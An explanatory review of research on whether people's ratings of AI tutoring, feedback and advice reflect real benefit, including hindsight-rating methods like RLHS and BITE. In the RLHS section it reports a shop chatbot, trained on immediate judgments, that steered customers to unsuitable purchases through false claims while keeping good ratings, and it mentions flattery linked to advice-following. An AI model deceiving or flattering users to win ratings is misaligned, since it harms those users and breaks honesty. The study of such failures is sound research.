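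Software sorted the responses by how much of the task they did for the student. It classified 55% as complete solutions and 40% as detailed explanations. Only 43 responses, or 0.3%, were hints, and 2% asked students to reason or try something themselves. Most students were asking for help with assignments and may have requested exactly what they got, so this pattern isn't evidence that training undervalued hints, even though we would expect to see it if training did.

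The students later took three exams without AI. Their earlier results and the kinds of messages they had sent explained between 12% and 30% of the variation in their exam scores. The average level of help they had received explained only another 1 to 2 percentage points, and this increase was not statistically significant for any exam. More direct help was associated with slightly higher scores on two exams and slightly lower scores on the other.

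This is a reason for caution about claiming that direct help always harms learning, but it doesn't contradict the trials. With so few hints in the data, Lee and colleagues were mostly comparing students who got more solutions with students who got more explanations. The software was also worst at telling these two apart, labelling 57 complete solutions as explanations in a check of 300 responses. Students weren't randomly assigned a level of help, so weaker students may have asked for more.

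Differences were easier to see in students' next messages. Students most often asked the chatbot to write something else after it gave a complete solution, and most often asked about a concept after it gave an explanation. These differences might help an evaluator who can see the next message, although Lee and colleagues could not establish that the chatbot's response caused them.

### Which kind of withheld help pays off

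In the Turkish trial, high-school students practised maths and then took an exam on similar problems in the same session. Those who practised with hints scored 3 to 5 points out of 100 higher than those given direct answers, depending on the method of analysis. However, they did only about as well as classmates who had practised from a textbook. Hints avoided the harm of direct answers but did not improve on ordinary practice, and that would not by itself justify giving a school an AI tutor.

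Some AI tutors have improved on ordinary teaching, but the studies don't isolate the effect of withholding the answer. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard trial in which physics students learned roughly twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test taken immediately afterwards. Rojas (2025) found that university students given structured access to AI with guardrails rated their course more highly, but their exam scores did not rise.

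The most promising approach may be to delay the answer until the learner has tried, as Rori does. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students training to be tutors. The trainees wrote what they would say to a pupil, and some could then ask an AI for an explanation and a better version of their response. Those who received this feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on a test at the end of the lesson. After Thomas and colleagues adjusted for keener learners asking for more feedback, the benefit was significant in only two of the seven lessons.

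There is little evidence from after the lesson. Oreopoulos and Low also ran a small experiment in one class, where they randomised access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. The AI's help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the estimated effect was still positive, but small and too imprecise to rule out zero. The Khanmigo trial lasted much longer, but can't separate the effect of hints from that of extra practice.

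Even the weaker result matters for preference comparisons, because the rater is comparing the hint with an answer rather than with a textbook. If the student has an exam later that day, the Turkish results suggest that the hint should get some credit for saving the marks the student would lose by copying, even if it teaches no more than a textbook. They don't show how much credit the hint deserves if the exam is a week away, or whether a beginner would be better off seeing the working.

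## Whether ratings of teaching, feedback and advice match their benefit

To rate a hint fairly, a rater has to recognise that it is helping even when it feels like hard work. Studies of teaching can test whether people do this, because researchers often ask students how much they learned and then test them. Most of these studies don't involve AI, and few ask anyone to choose between two responses, but they measure both opinion and outcome, which studies of preference comparisons seldom do.

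### Learning more while feeling you learned less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran an experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week, they randomly divided each class between two rooms. In one room, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved example problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups while an instructor walked around asking questions and offering help, and then saw the same full solutions. The rooms swapped formats for the next topic, so every student experienced both.

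Each class ended with a short survey and then a multiple-choice test written by a colleague who had not seen the teaching materials. The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also agreed more strongly after a lecture that they wished all their physics courses were taught that way.

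In the survey, students misjudged how much they had just learned. They took the test straight afterwards, so they didn't have to predict a distant benefit, and knowing more about the future would not have corrected their mistake.

Deslauriers and colleagues think the smoothness of the lectures misled students. When they interviewed 17 students, 15 said the active classes felt disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. In a further analysis, students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and after adjusting for this rating, the format itself made no difference to how much they felt they had learned. This evidence is weakened by the fact that both ratings came from the same survey, since a student who enjoyed the class would probably agree with every favourable statement in it.

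In the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers says learning and the feeling of learning are "strongly anticorrelated". The experiment shows this between the two teaching formats, as the one with higher test scores got lower ratings. This doesn't imply that, within a class, the students who felt they learned most had learned least. The difference between formats matters more for training an AI assistant, because training changes how the assistant responds, not who its users are.

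Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that students liked the active classes and felt they had learned from them, but felt even more positive about a highly polished lecture. Students asked to choose between the two would probably have picked the lecture, but a thumbs up or down for each class might have hidden that preference because both could have received a thumbs up.

Other studies found different patterns. In a randomised trial in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions than in the lectures. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better at judging their own learning. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop. In one, students took part in an experiment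 and analysed their own data, while in the other they heard about the experiment and analysed existing data. The active version led to more knowledge and confidence but no better evaluations. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a modest difference in evaluations.

Students may also come to appreciate active classes. In another physics course taught this way, Deslauriers and colleagues had the instructor give a 20-minute talk near the start about why the method works. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of the method's effectiveness had improved. We can't tell how much the talk contributed, because students could also have changed their minds after seeing their own results.

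### Ratings of teachers and results in the next course

A test at the end of a class doesn't measure most of the delayed benefit. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) followed students into later courses at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses, sets a common exam in each course, and requires everyone to take follow-on courses, so students can't pick an easy teacher or avoid the next course.

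Using records of more than 10,000 students, Carrell and West found that professors who raised results in the introductory course got better ratings. But students of better-rated professors tended to do worse in the follow-on courses. One explanation is that some professors prepare students narrowly for the exam, whereas others teach more of the underlying subject and get lower ratings for it. Students of demanding professors may also have learned to work harder.

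In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (2014), Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari found a similar conflict at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got lower ratings. The weather also affected the ratings, which suggests that students were partly rating how pleasant the experience had been. Ratings from classes with more high-ability students agreed better with teachers' effects on later performance.

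These two studies come closest to the third possible finding for preference comparisons, in which people regularly favour what serves them worse later. At the Air Force Academy, teachers with higher ratings tended to improve their students' immediate exam results but benefit them less later. But both studies estimate small differences between teachers, and two institutions are too few to establish that ratings generally work this way.

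Many more studies compare teachers who give the same course and set the same exam. Cohen's 1981 review of these studies found an average correlation of 0.43 between the ratings teachers received and their students' results, and universities long cited it to defend such ratings. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, argue that this figure depended heavily on very small studies, where large correlations often arise by chance and are more likely to get published. After adjusting for study size and for what students already knew, they found almost no relationship.

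That result doesn't show that ratings are worthless, because teachers who share a syllabus and an exam may differ too little in effectiveness for ratings to detect it. Marsh and Roche (1997), in *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective*, defend questionnaires that rate qualities such as clarity, organisation and workload separately, and warn against relying on a single overall score. The same concern applies to reward models that score a response with a single number. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), in *Professor Qualities and Student Achievement*, offer more direct counter-evidence from a large Canadian university, where teachers whom students considered effective had students with somewhat better outcomes, while a teacher's rank and salary predicted little.

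Deslauriers's own experience also suggests some relationship between ratings and learning. He told Inside Higher Ed that student ratings rose in all of the dozen or so Harvard courses that he and his colleagues had converted to active learning. If learning also improved in these courses, as he expected, ratings can reflect a large improvement in a whole course even if they rank its teachers poorly.

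Teachers also respond to ratings, much as a model responds to a reward. Deslauriers and colleagues cite research finding that a third of instructors who try active teaching eventually return to lecturing, and that many of them blame student complaints. Some may have taught the active classes badly, in which case the complaints were useful. But an instructor who gives up in the first few weeks never finds out whether students would have come to accept the method.

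### A questioning tutor that students rated lower

Two experiments with AI tutors measured both ratings and learning, with nearly opposite results. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in a graduate robotics course at EPFL in Switzerland to one of two tutors for three programming labs over six weeks. The Socratic tutor responded with open questions instead of solutions. When a request was vague or merely asked for a solution, the prompt-refining tutor asked the student to improve it and suggested two better versions. It answered once the request was good enough.

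Most of the analysis covers the 66 students who attended the third lab. Those with the Socratic tutor completed less of the first lab's tasks, but the groups did not differ in the next two. Tests before and after each lab showed no difference in learning between the groups in the first two labs, but in the third the Socratic group gained 0.72 standard deviations more.

That figure overstates the Socratic tutor's advantage, because its students started the third lab 0.52 standard deviations behind and finished it only about 0.20 ahead. Most of their extra gain was therefore catching up. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by more typical ones. The tests before and after the lab also used partly different kinds of questions. One favourable result out of three labs, with so few students, is promising but not firm evidence that questioning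 taught them more.

Students nevertheless rated the Socratic tutor about half a standard deviation lower for helping them learn. They also rated it lower for helping them write useful prompts, which was reasonable, since the other tutor was designed to teach that. The gap for helping them solve the task was similar in size but not statistically significant. These ratings appear to come from an end-of-course survey, so students had had weeks to notice any benefit.

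The students may have benefited from the Socratic tutor without noticing. After the labs, 52 students used an ordinary version of the chatbot for a three-week project. Thirteen of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. Project groups with more students who mainly asked such questions did better in an oral exam than groups with more students who mainly asked for help fixing errors. But Brender and colleagues found no direct link between the tutor students had used and their group's exam result, and students who ask questions to understand may simply be more interested in the subject.

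### A questioning tutor that people preferred

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) predicted that a Socratic tutor would take longer, feel more burdensome and teach no more. They recruited 400 adults online who had failed to write an equation for the dimensions of a fenced field. Participants learned to handle complications such as a gate in three practice problems. With 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, the equation for a rectangular yard is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

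Asher and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of feedback, which they received only after attempting each problem. Some saw only the correct answer, some also got a standard explanation, and some got an additional AI explanation of their mistake. The rest talked to an AI tutor that asked guiding questions, but gave the answer if they had not found it after six replies. Participants then rated the session and took a test. Ratings in the table are on a six-point scale.

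| Type of feedback | Test: practised skills | Test: hardest question | Feedback was helpful | Session prepared me well | Session was frustrating | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 46% | 4.18 | 3.80 | 3.13 | 6.8 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 41% | 4.43 | 3.85 | 3.23 | 6.8 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 36% | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.05 | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 42% | 5.03 | 4.67 | 2.53 | 13.3 |

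The Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the practised skills than the two explanation groups, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). It had no significant advantage on the hardest question, which combined several skills, or on a question like the one everyone had failed at the start. Participants found the Socratic sessions more interesting and less frustrating, although they took nearly twice as long. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems.

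The ratings therefore identified the best kind of feedback for the practised skills, but were less reliable about explanations. Participants who got an explanation or the Socratic tutor rated their feedback as more helpful than those who saw only the answer did, but they did not score reliably higher on any part of the test. On the hardest question, the answer-only group had the highest average score despite rating its feedback lowest. That difference could easily be chance, but the scores showed no sign of the benefit participants thought they were getting.

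Individual ratings were also only weakly related to results. The correlation between how helpful people found the feedback and their score on the practised skills was 0.26. If both measures followed a bell curve, then of two randomly chosen participants, the one who found the feedback more helpful would have the higher score about 58% of the time. Part of this correlation arises because people who got the practice problems right at the first attempt gave higher ratings and did better in the test. Adjusting for this reduces the correlation to about 0.15.

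### Why the ratings differed

Asher and colleagues think that struggling feels worthwhile when it ends in success. Their tutor guided participants to a correct equation after 131 of 206 errors, or 64%. Among people with the same number of correct first attempts, each corrected error was associated with 0.43 standard deviations less frustration and a test score 0.41 standard deviations higher. More able people probably corrected more errors, so this doesn't prove that the corrections caused the benefits.

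The Harvard results fit the same explanation. Students in the active classes eventually saw a full solution, but they may not have reached it themselves. Of the 17 students Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed, 10 worried that their mistakes would go uncorrected. The EPFL tutor kept asking questions throughout the conversation and was not designed to give the solution at the end. Brender and colleagues don't report how often students reached the solution themselves, which would be the most useful fact for testing this explanation.

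The two studies also compared the Socratic tutor with different alternatives. At EPFL, students could get an answer from the other tutor by submitting a better prompt, and in the third lab they copied 17 of the 35 prompts it suggested. At Carnegie Mellon, the alternative gave participants one fixed piece of feedback before they moved on to the next problem. Only the Socratic group could ask a question or try again. The Socratic tutor therefore offered less immediate help than the alternative at EPFL, but arguably more than the one at Carnegie Mellon.

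The EPFL students also had programming tasks to complete in 75 minutes, and each question from the tutor could delay them. The Carnegie Mellon participants were paid for a session of about 20 minutes and had no assignment to finish. Someone doing homework is more like the EPFL students. But having a task to finish doesn't always make hints unpopular, since the pupils in the Turkish trial also had problems to get through and still found practising with the hint-giving chatbot useful.

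The Carnegie Mellon tutor's tone may have helped as well. It encouraged participants even when they were wrong, and responded to one correct equation with "fantastic job!" Asher and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of this tone, among other features, from those of the questions. A blunter tutor might have taught just as much but got lower ratings, and a written explanation might have been rated higher if it had included the same praise.

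### Criticism and encouragement

Even frank criticism can fail to help people later. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 measurements of feedback's effect on performance. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. They argue that feedback works better when it directs attention to the task than when it directs attention to the self, which both harsh criticism and praise can do.

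This affects how to interpret low ratings of honest disagreement. A user who dislikes being told that their business plan is naive may be reacting to a comment about themselves, which might not have helped them anyway. A response that points out a missing cost in the plan gives them something to fix. If raters mark down only the first response, they could be recognising a real difference in usefulness.

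Wanting encouragement can also be reasonable at some stages. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2012), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, found that novices sought and responded more to positive feedback, and experts to negative feedback. In one of their studies, advanced French students were more interested than beginners in a teacher who would point out their mistakes. In their account, beginners are still deciding whether to commit, and praise helps them do so, while people who are already committed want to know where they are falling short.

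A beginner who picks the encouraging response over the critical one may therefore be choosing what will keep them going. But the same response could deny an advanced learner the correction they wanted. If most raters are beginners, a reward model without information about who is asking will tend to score the feedback beginners prefer higher for everyone. Expert annotators could cause the opposite problem by preferring criticism that a beginner isn't ready for.

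### Advice that people value or follow

Advice is closer to what an AI assistant usually provides. *Tips from the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports experiments in which more than 8,000 people played games after receiving written advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from others, but participants believed it had helped them more, even though they didn't know how well their adviser had played. The best players had written more advice, and participants seem to have mistaken quantity for quality.

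These participants had used the advice and were still wrong about how much it helped. They couldn't see how they would have done with someone else's tips, and nearly everyone who follows advice from an AI lacks the same comparison.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for two to three weeks. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Of those who discussed a personal issue, 75.6% later said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which had also received suggestions from GPT-4o.

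Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal issue and people who had discussed hobbies gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. Immediately after the conversation, a combined measure of mood and well-being was slightly lower in the personal-issue group, but this gap had disappeared by the follow-up. A rating based on how people felt straight afterwards would therefore have favoured the hobby conversations, even though neither group was better off than the other at the follow-up.

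The trial compared the advice with another AI conversation, so it can't show whether the advice was better than none. Well-being after three weeks may also be the wrong measure for some of the advice. Someone who follows good career advice might not get a new job for months, and someone who takes better care of their health may not feel happier for it.

The trial does show that a developer shouldn't treat following advice as proof that it worked. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. Right after the conversation, they rated how valuable, safe and concrete the advice was, but none of these ratings predicted whether they followed it once the researchers accounted for how far they intended to. An exploratory analysis linked flattery to more advice-following, although an overall measure of sycophancy showed no clear link. But people don't follow all advice.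 *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

High ratings from experts may also fail to show that AI advice helps. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above top-voted Reddit advice for effectiveness and warmth. They ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Their effectiveness rankings are predictions about what would help, and the Luettgau trial is a reason to test such predictions before accepting them.

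### From a whole session to one response

A student who rates a course or tutoring session has experienced the effort it took and knows whether they succeeded, but someone making a single-turn comparison has neither kind of information. In the fencing problem, the rater might see an opening question about the perimeter of a yard without a gate, next to a complete equation and an explanation. The rater wouldn't see that this kind of questioning led people to the right answer in about two-thirds of cases. The good ratings at Carnegie Mellon therefore don't mean that the tutor's first question would win a comparison.

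The poor ratings at Harvard and EPFL don't transfer directly to annotators either, because they partly reflect frustration that an annotator reading a hint for someone else's homework doesn't feel.

People comparing single AI responses probably also mistake visible qualities for useful ones. Smooth delivery misled the Harvard students, and the amount of advice misled the readers in Levari's experiments. At Carnegie Mellon, people valued explanations that did not measurably improve their scores. A rater can see all three in a single response. Levari's experiments are the closest match, because participants judged a short piece of written advice rather than a course.

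Expert raters may help somewhat. The medical students preferred active teaching, and the ratings from Bocconi's stronger classes agreed better with later results. But these were differences between groups of students in different settings, so something other than expertise could explain them. To judge a physics hint, an annotator also needs to know how beginners learn physics, which someone who knows the subject well may not know.

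Developers who want to check their raters' judgment also have to choose when to measure the benefit. The two AI tutor trials and the Harvard experiment tested students within minutes of the help. At the Air Force Academy, student ratings matched results on the exam at the end of the course but not results in the next course.

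## Asking for the rating after the consequences

A rater who knows how the student did on Friday's test no longer has to guess whether the hint helped. Developers could wait for the consequences of a response, then collect hindsight ratings and train on those, but this is slow, many users would never return to give a second rating, and bad advice would already have harmed someone by the time it was rated. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead.

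### Simulating what happens next

Most of their experiments take place in an imaginary online shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot can see the full details of three televisions, while the customer has to ask. Training then has five steps:

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
2. A language model playing the customer reads the conversation and chooses one of the televisions, or none.
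3. A simulator, which is also a language model, works out what the choice leads to, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The simulated customer, who has visited two such shops, decides which gave the better service in the light of what happened.
5. The chatbot trains on these judgments in the usual way, through a reward model or direct preference optimisation.

As a baseline, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on judgments made without step 3. Their method therefore still compares two alternatives and changes only when the judgment is made.

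Without step 3, the judgment depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out. This expectation is the foresight value, and the simulator replaces it with a hindsight value:

foresight value = sum of (probability the user gives each situation × its value to the user)

hindsight value = sum of (probability the simulator gives each situation × its value to the user)

Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. None of the three televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 95% sure that this is true. The purchase then has a foresight value of (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × −1) = 0.90. A customer who hears the truth buys nothing and gets 0, so a judgment based on foresight rates the lie above the truth. A simulator given the real specifications assigns the purchase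 a hindsight value of −1, which is lower than the 0 the customer gets after hearing the truth.

This works only if the simulator ignores what the chatbot told the customer. If its prompt included the conversation and it took the claim as true, as the customer did, it would simulate someone happily watching 8K films, and the lie would score 0.90 in hindsight too. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that the chatbot can affect the simulation only by influencing what the customer buys.

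They argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to deceive, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. But a chatbot can steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K resolution, buying it would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and a chatbot that persuaded the customer to buy it would score higher than an honest one. Likewise, a simulator that predicted every hint would work would reward the chatbot for giving hints to students who were only going to type "idk".

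The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps distorts the difference in value between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per day and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 with no simulation, 4.3 after a week and 0.4 after 30 days, out of a possible total of 10. A simulation that stopped on Thursday would give the hint no credit for Friday's test.

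In the simulated shop, the timing of the judgment made a large difference. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase on a scale like the one above, except that a suitable product earned less than 1 if a cheaper suitable one was available. When they trained the small model Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning on immediate judgments, its simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average score was −0.71 because most of them bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight judgments raised the average to +0.18. The average was still +0.12 when the simulator was Llama 2 7B itself instead of a model ten times its size. Versions of the experiment with restaurant recommendations and course advice had similar results.

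### What real shoppers noticed

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two of the trained chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B. In each of 10 shopping scenarios, 10 people used the chatbot trained on immediate judgments and 10 used the one trained on hindsight judgments. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

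| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments (RLHF) | Chatbot trained on hindsight judgments (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (value of the purchase, from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility, an outcome measure, showed that one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing, while the other left them clearly better off. Yet their immediate ratings were almost the same. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random user of the worse chatbot would have given a higher immediate rating than a random user of the better one about 51% of the time. With hindsight, the better chatbot would have got the higher rating about 71% of the time.

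So people's immediate ratings favoured neither the honest chatbot nor the other one. Among users of the worse chatbot, ratings also didn't correlate significantly with how much they got out of it. If people's comparisons followed the same pattern, training on them would neither reward nor discourage false claims, and any small visible advantage could decide which chatbot won. However, each participant saw only one chatbot. Seeing two chatbots contradict each other might have made people suspicious of both.

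The study also can't show that people's immediate judgments would have taught a chatbot to lie, because a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, made all the judgments used in training. Liang and colleagues compared the model's judgments with people's in ten other scenarios, each with 30 participants. The shop most participants preferred matched the model's choice in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. That is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement were only 75%, all ten would still match about 6% of the time. The majority preference also doesn't show how divided the participants were.

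The shopping result has some bearing on telling people unwelcome truths, because telling a customer that no television meets their needs is a mild form of honest disagreement. But the shopping task suits rating in hindsight unusually well, since a customer can check a claim about a television's resolution as soon as they have bought it. No single fact would show that a student had gained from struggling with a percentage problem. A simulator would have to predict how much the student learned, which even the trials of AI tutors leave uncertain.

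The experiment also did not include refusals, although the trained models' scores on a separate privacy test give a hint of how the training might affect refusals. One part of the test consists of requests for people's email addresses, which a model may have picked up from its training data. Llama 3 8B originally refused 62% of these requests. It refused 58% after training on immediate judgments in the shop and 71% after training on hindsight judgments. Neither kind of training had involved privacy. The same models barely changed on a test of sycophancy, and repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

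### Asking again after real events

For their two-week study, Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that uses real events instead of simulated ones. When someone discusses one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, BITE prompts them to rate the response. It then monitors their Gmail for a message that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. If one arrives, BITE shows them the old response and prompts them to rate it again.

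BITE recorded 182 conversations from eight people. Of the conversations, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The table shows how the ratings changed on five-point scales.

| What people rated | Ratings that fell | Ratings that rose | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 32 | 8 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
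| Clarity | 29 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five average ratings became less favourable to the AI, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for testing five ratings. Clarity ratings fell in 29 cases and rose in none, which would be overwhelming evidence if the cases were independent. The p-value of 0.068 for clarity suggests that the test effectively had only a handful of independent cases, perhaps because it compared people rather than ratings.

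The interviews show more about why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another followed a recipe and found that it was confusing and made less food than expected. But a participant who read papers after discussing a school project raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy, so checking an answer doesn't always lower its rating.

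An email is also weak evidence of a consequence. About 69% of the conversations BITE recorded were about homework, and an email that mentions the same assignment may not show how well the student did. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that the email only prompts reflection, and that without an outcome measure they can't tell better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias. People rated one response at a time, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred a different one.

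### How often people change their minds anyway

People revise their choices even when they have learned nothing new about the consequences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. Those ten preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". In some of the other 24 comparisons, they may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response.

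It isn't unusual for people to change a rating when they see the same thing again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then saw the same pairs much later in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases.

If a third of choices change after people see the consequences, the consequences may not be the cause. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. Random changes should roughly balance, but if the original choices were biased against candour, people should switch towards candid responses more often than away from them.

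### Testing a dataset for bias

Suppose researchers have 500 pairs of responses to people's business plans. One response in each pair points out a serious weakness, and the other is more flattering. Raters choose between them immediately, then choose again after seeing what happened to the people who got each response. These invented results show how the choices might change:

| | Later chose candid | Later chose flattering | Total |
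|---|---|---|---|
| First chose candid | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| First chose flattering | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 260 | 240 | 500 |

Raters switched towards the candid response in 120 pairs and away from it in 60, so its share of the choices rose from 40% to 52%. The other 320 choices stayed the same. This 64% agreement rate is close to the 68% found when people had seen no consequences.

McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after choices, uses only the pairs in which the choice changed:

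(120 − 60)² / (120 + 60) = 3,600 / 180 = 20

If switches in either direction were equally likely, a statistic above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time, and one of 20 or more about once in 130,000 tests. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the imbalance. However, the calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If ten raters judged 50 pairs each, one rater who changed their mind could account for many of the switches.

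The researchers also have to ask again about pairs regardless of which response won at first. If they asked again only about the 300 pairs where flattery won, every switch would favour candour, and random changes in ratings would look like people learning from experience.

Even a real shift in preference may have a cause other than the outcomes. People might value candour more after a few days' thought, or because they were asked twice. One BITE participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the AI affirmed them. The researchers therefore need a randomly assigned control group that chooses again after the same delay without seeing any outcomes.

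Suppose the control group also judges 500 pairs, and switches towards candour in 100 and away from it in 70. That is a net gain of 6 points without seeing any outcomes, so only 6 of the original 12 points can be attributed to the outcomes. The margin of error on this difference is about 7 points, so an effect that looked certain could now be zero. If the control group's switches had been balanced at 90 each way, the full 12 points would remain, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 19.

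Finding outcomes to show raters is harder than analysing their choices. A rater has to see what follows from both responses, but each user receives only one. BITE avoids this problem by dropping the comparison, and Liang and colleagues avoid it by simulating both shops. Researchers who want real outcomes could randomly give similar users one response or the other, then show raters what happened in each group.

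### Judging by luck

Raters who know how things turned out may find it hard to judge a response fairly, because hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found this bias when they compared the same people's probability judgments before and after learning the outcome, and when they compared people who knew the outcome with people who didn't. After a business has failed, a rater may think that any competent adviser would have predicted the failure, and mark down an assistant that gave the plan a fair chance of success. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to warn users too often.

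Hindsight bias does not appear in every kind of judgment. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had before it happened. A study of hindsight ratings should therefore store the original rating, as BITE does, rather than ask people to recall it.

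AI judges may be easier to correct. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models an everyday situation, revealed the outcome, and asked how likely it had seemed from the situation alone. When the prompt told them to set the outcome aside, four current setups (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash) gave estimates no higher than when they hadn't been shown the outcome. Without that instruction, estimates rose by about 4 percentage points for Sonnet and 1 point for one setting of Gemini. The situations came from a public test that the models may have been trained on.

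Telling judges to set the outcome aside makes sense if a developer wants to know whether a response was reasonable, given what the assistant knew. But judges need the outcome to decide whether the response helped, and ignoring it would turn the hindsight rating back into an immediate one.

People also confuse these questions, which leads to outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this bias in raters who understood that they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated a physician's decision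 to operate at 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports the same bias among more than 2,000 people, in a version where the failed operation had the lower risk of death, 2% instead of 8%. Participants still rated the decision lower after the failure (0.88) than after the success (1.66).

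A comparison records which response did better, but not by how much, and averaging over many cases doesn't fix this. With enough cases, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out, and a response that usually helps would usually get good ratings. But suppose 100 people describe the same mild symptom, and one of them is seriously ill. One response tells them to rest and the other tells them to see a doctor. In 99 cases, a rater who knows the outcome prefers the advice to rest, because it saved a pointless appointment, but in the remaining case that advice was disastrous.

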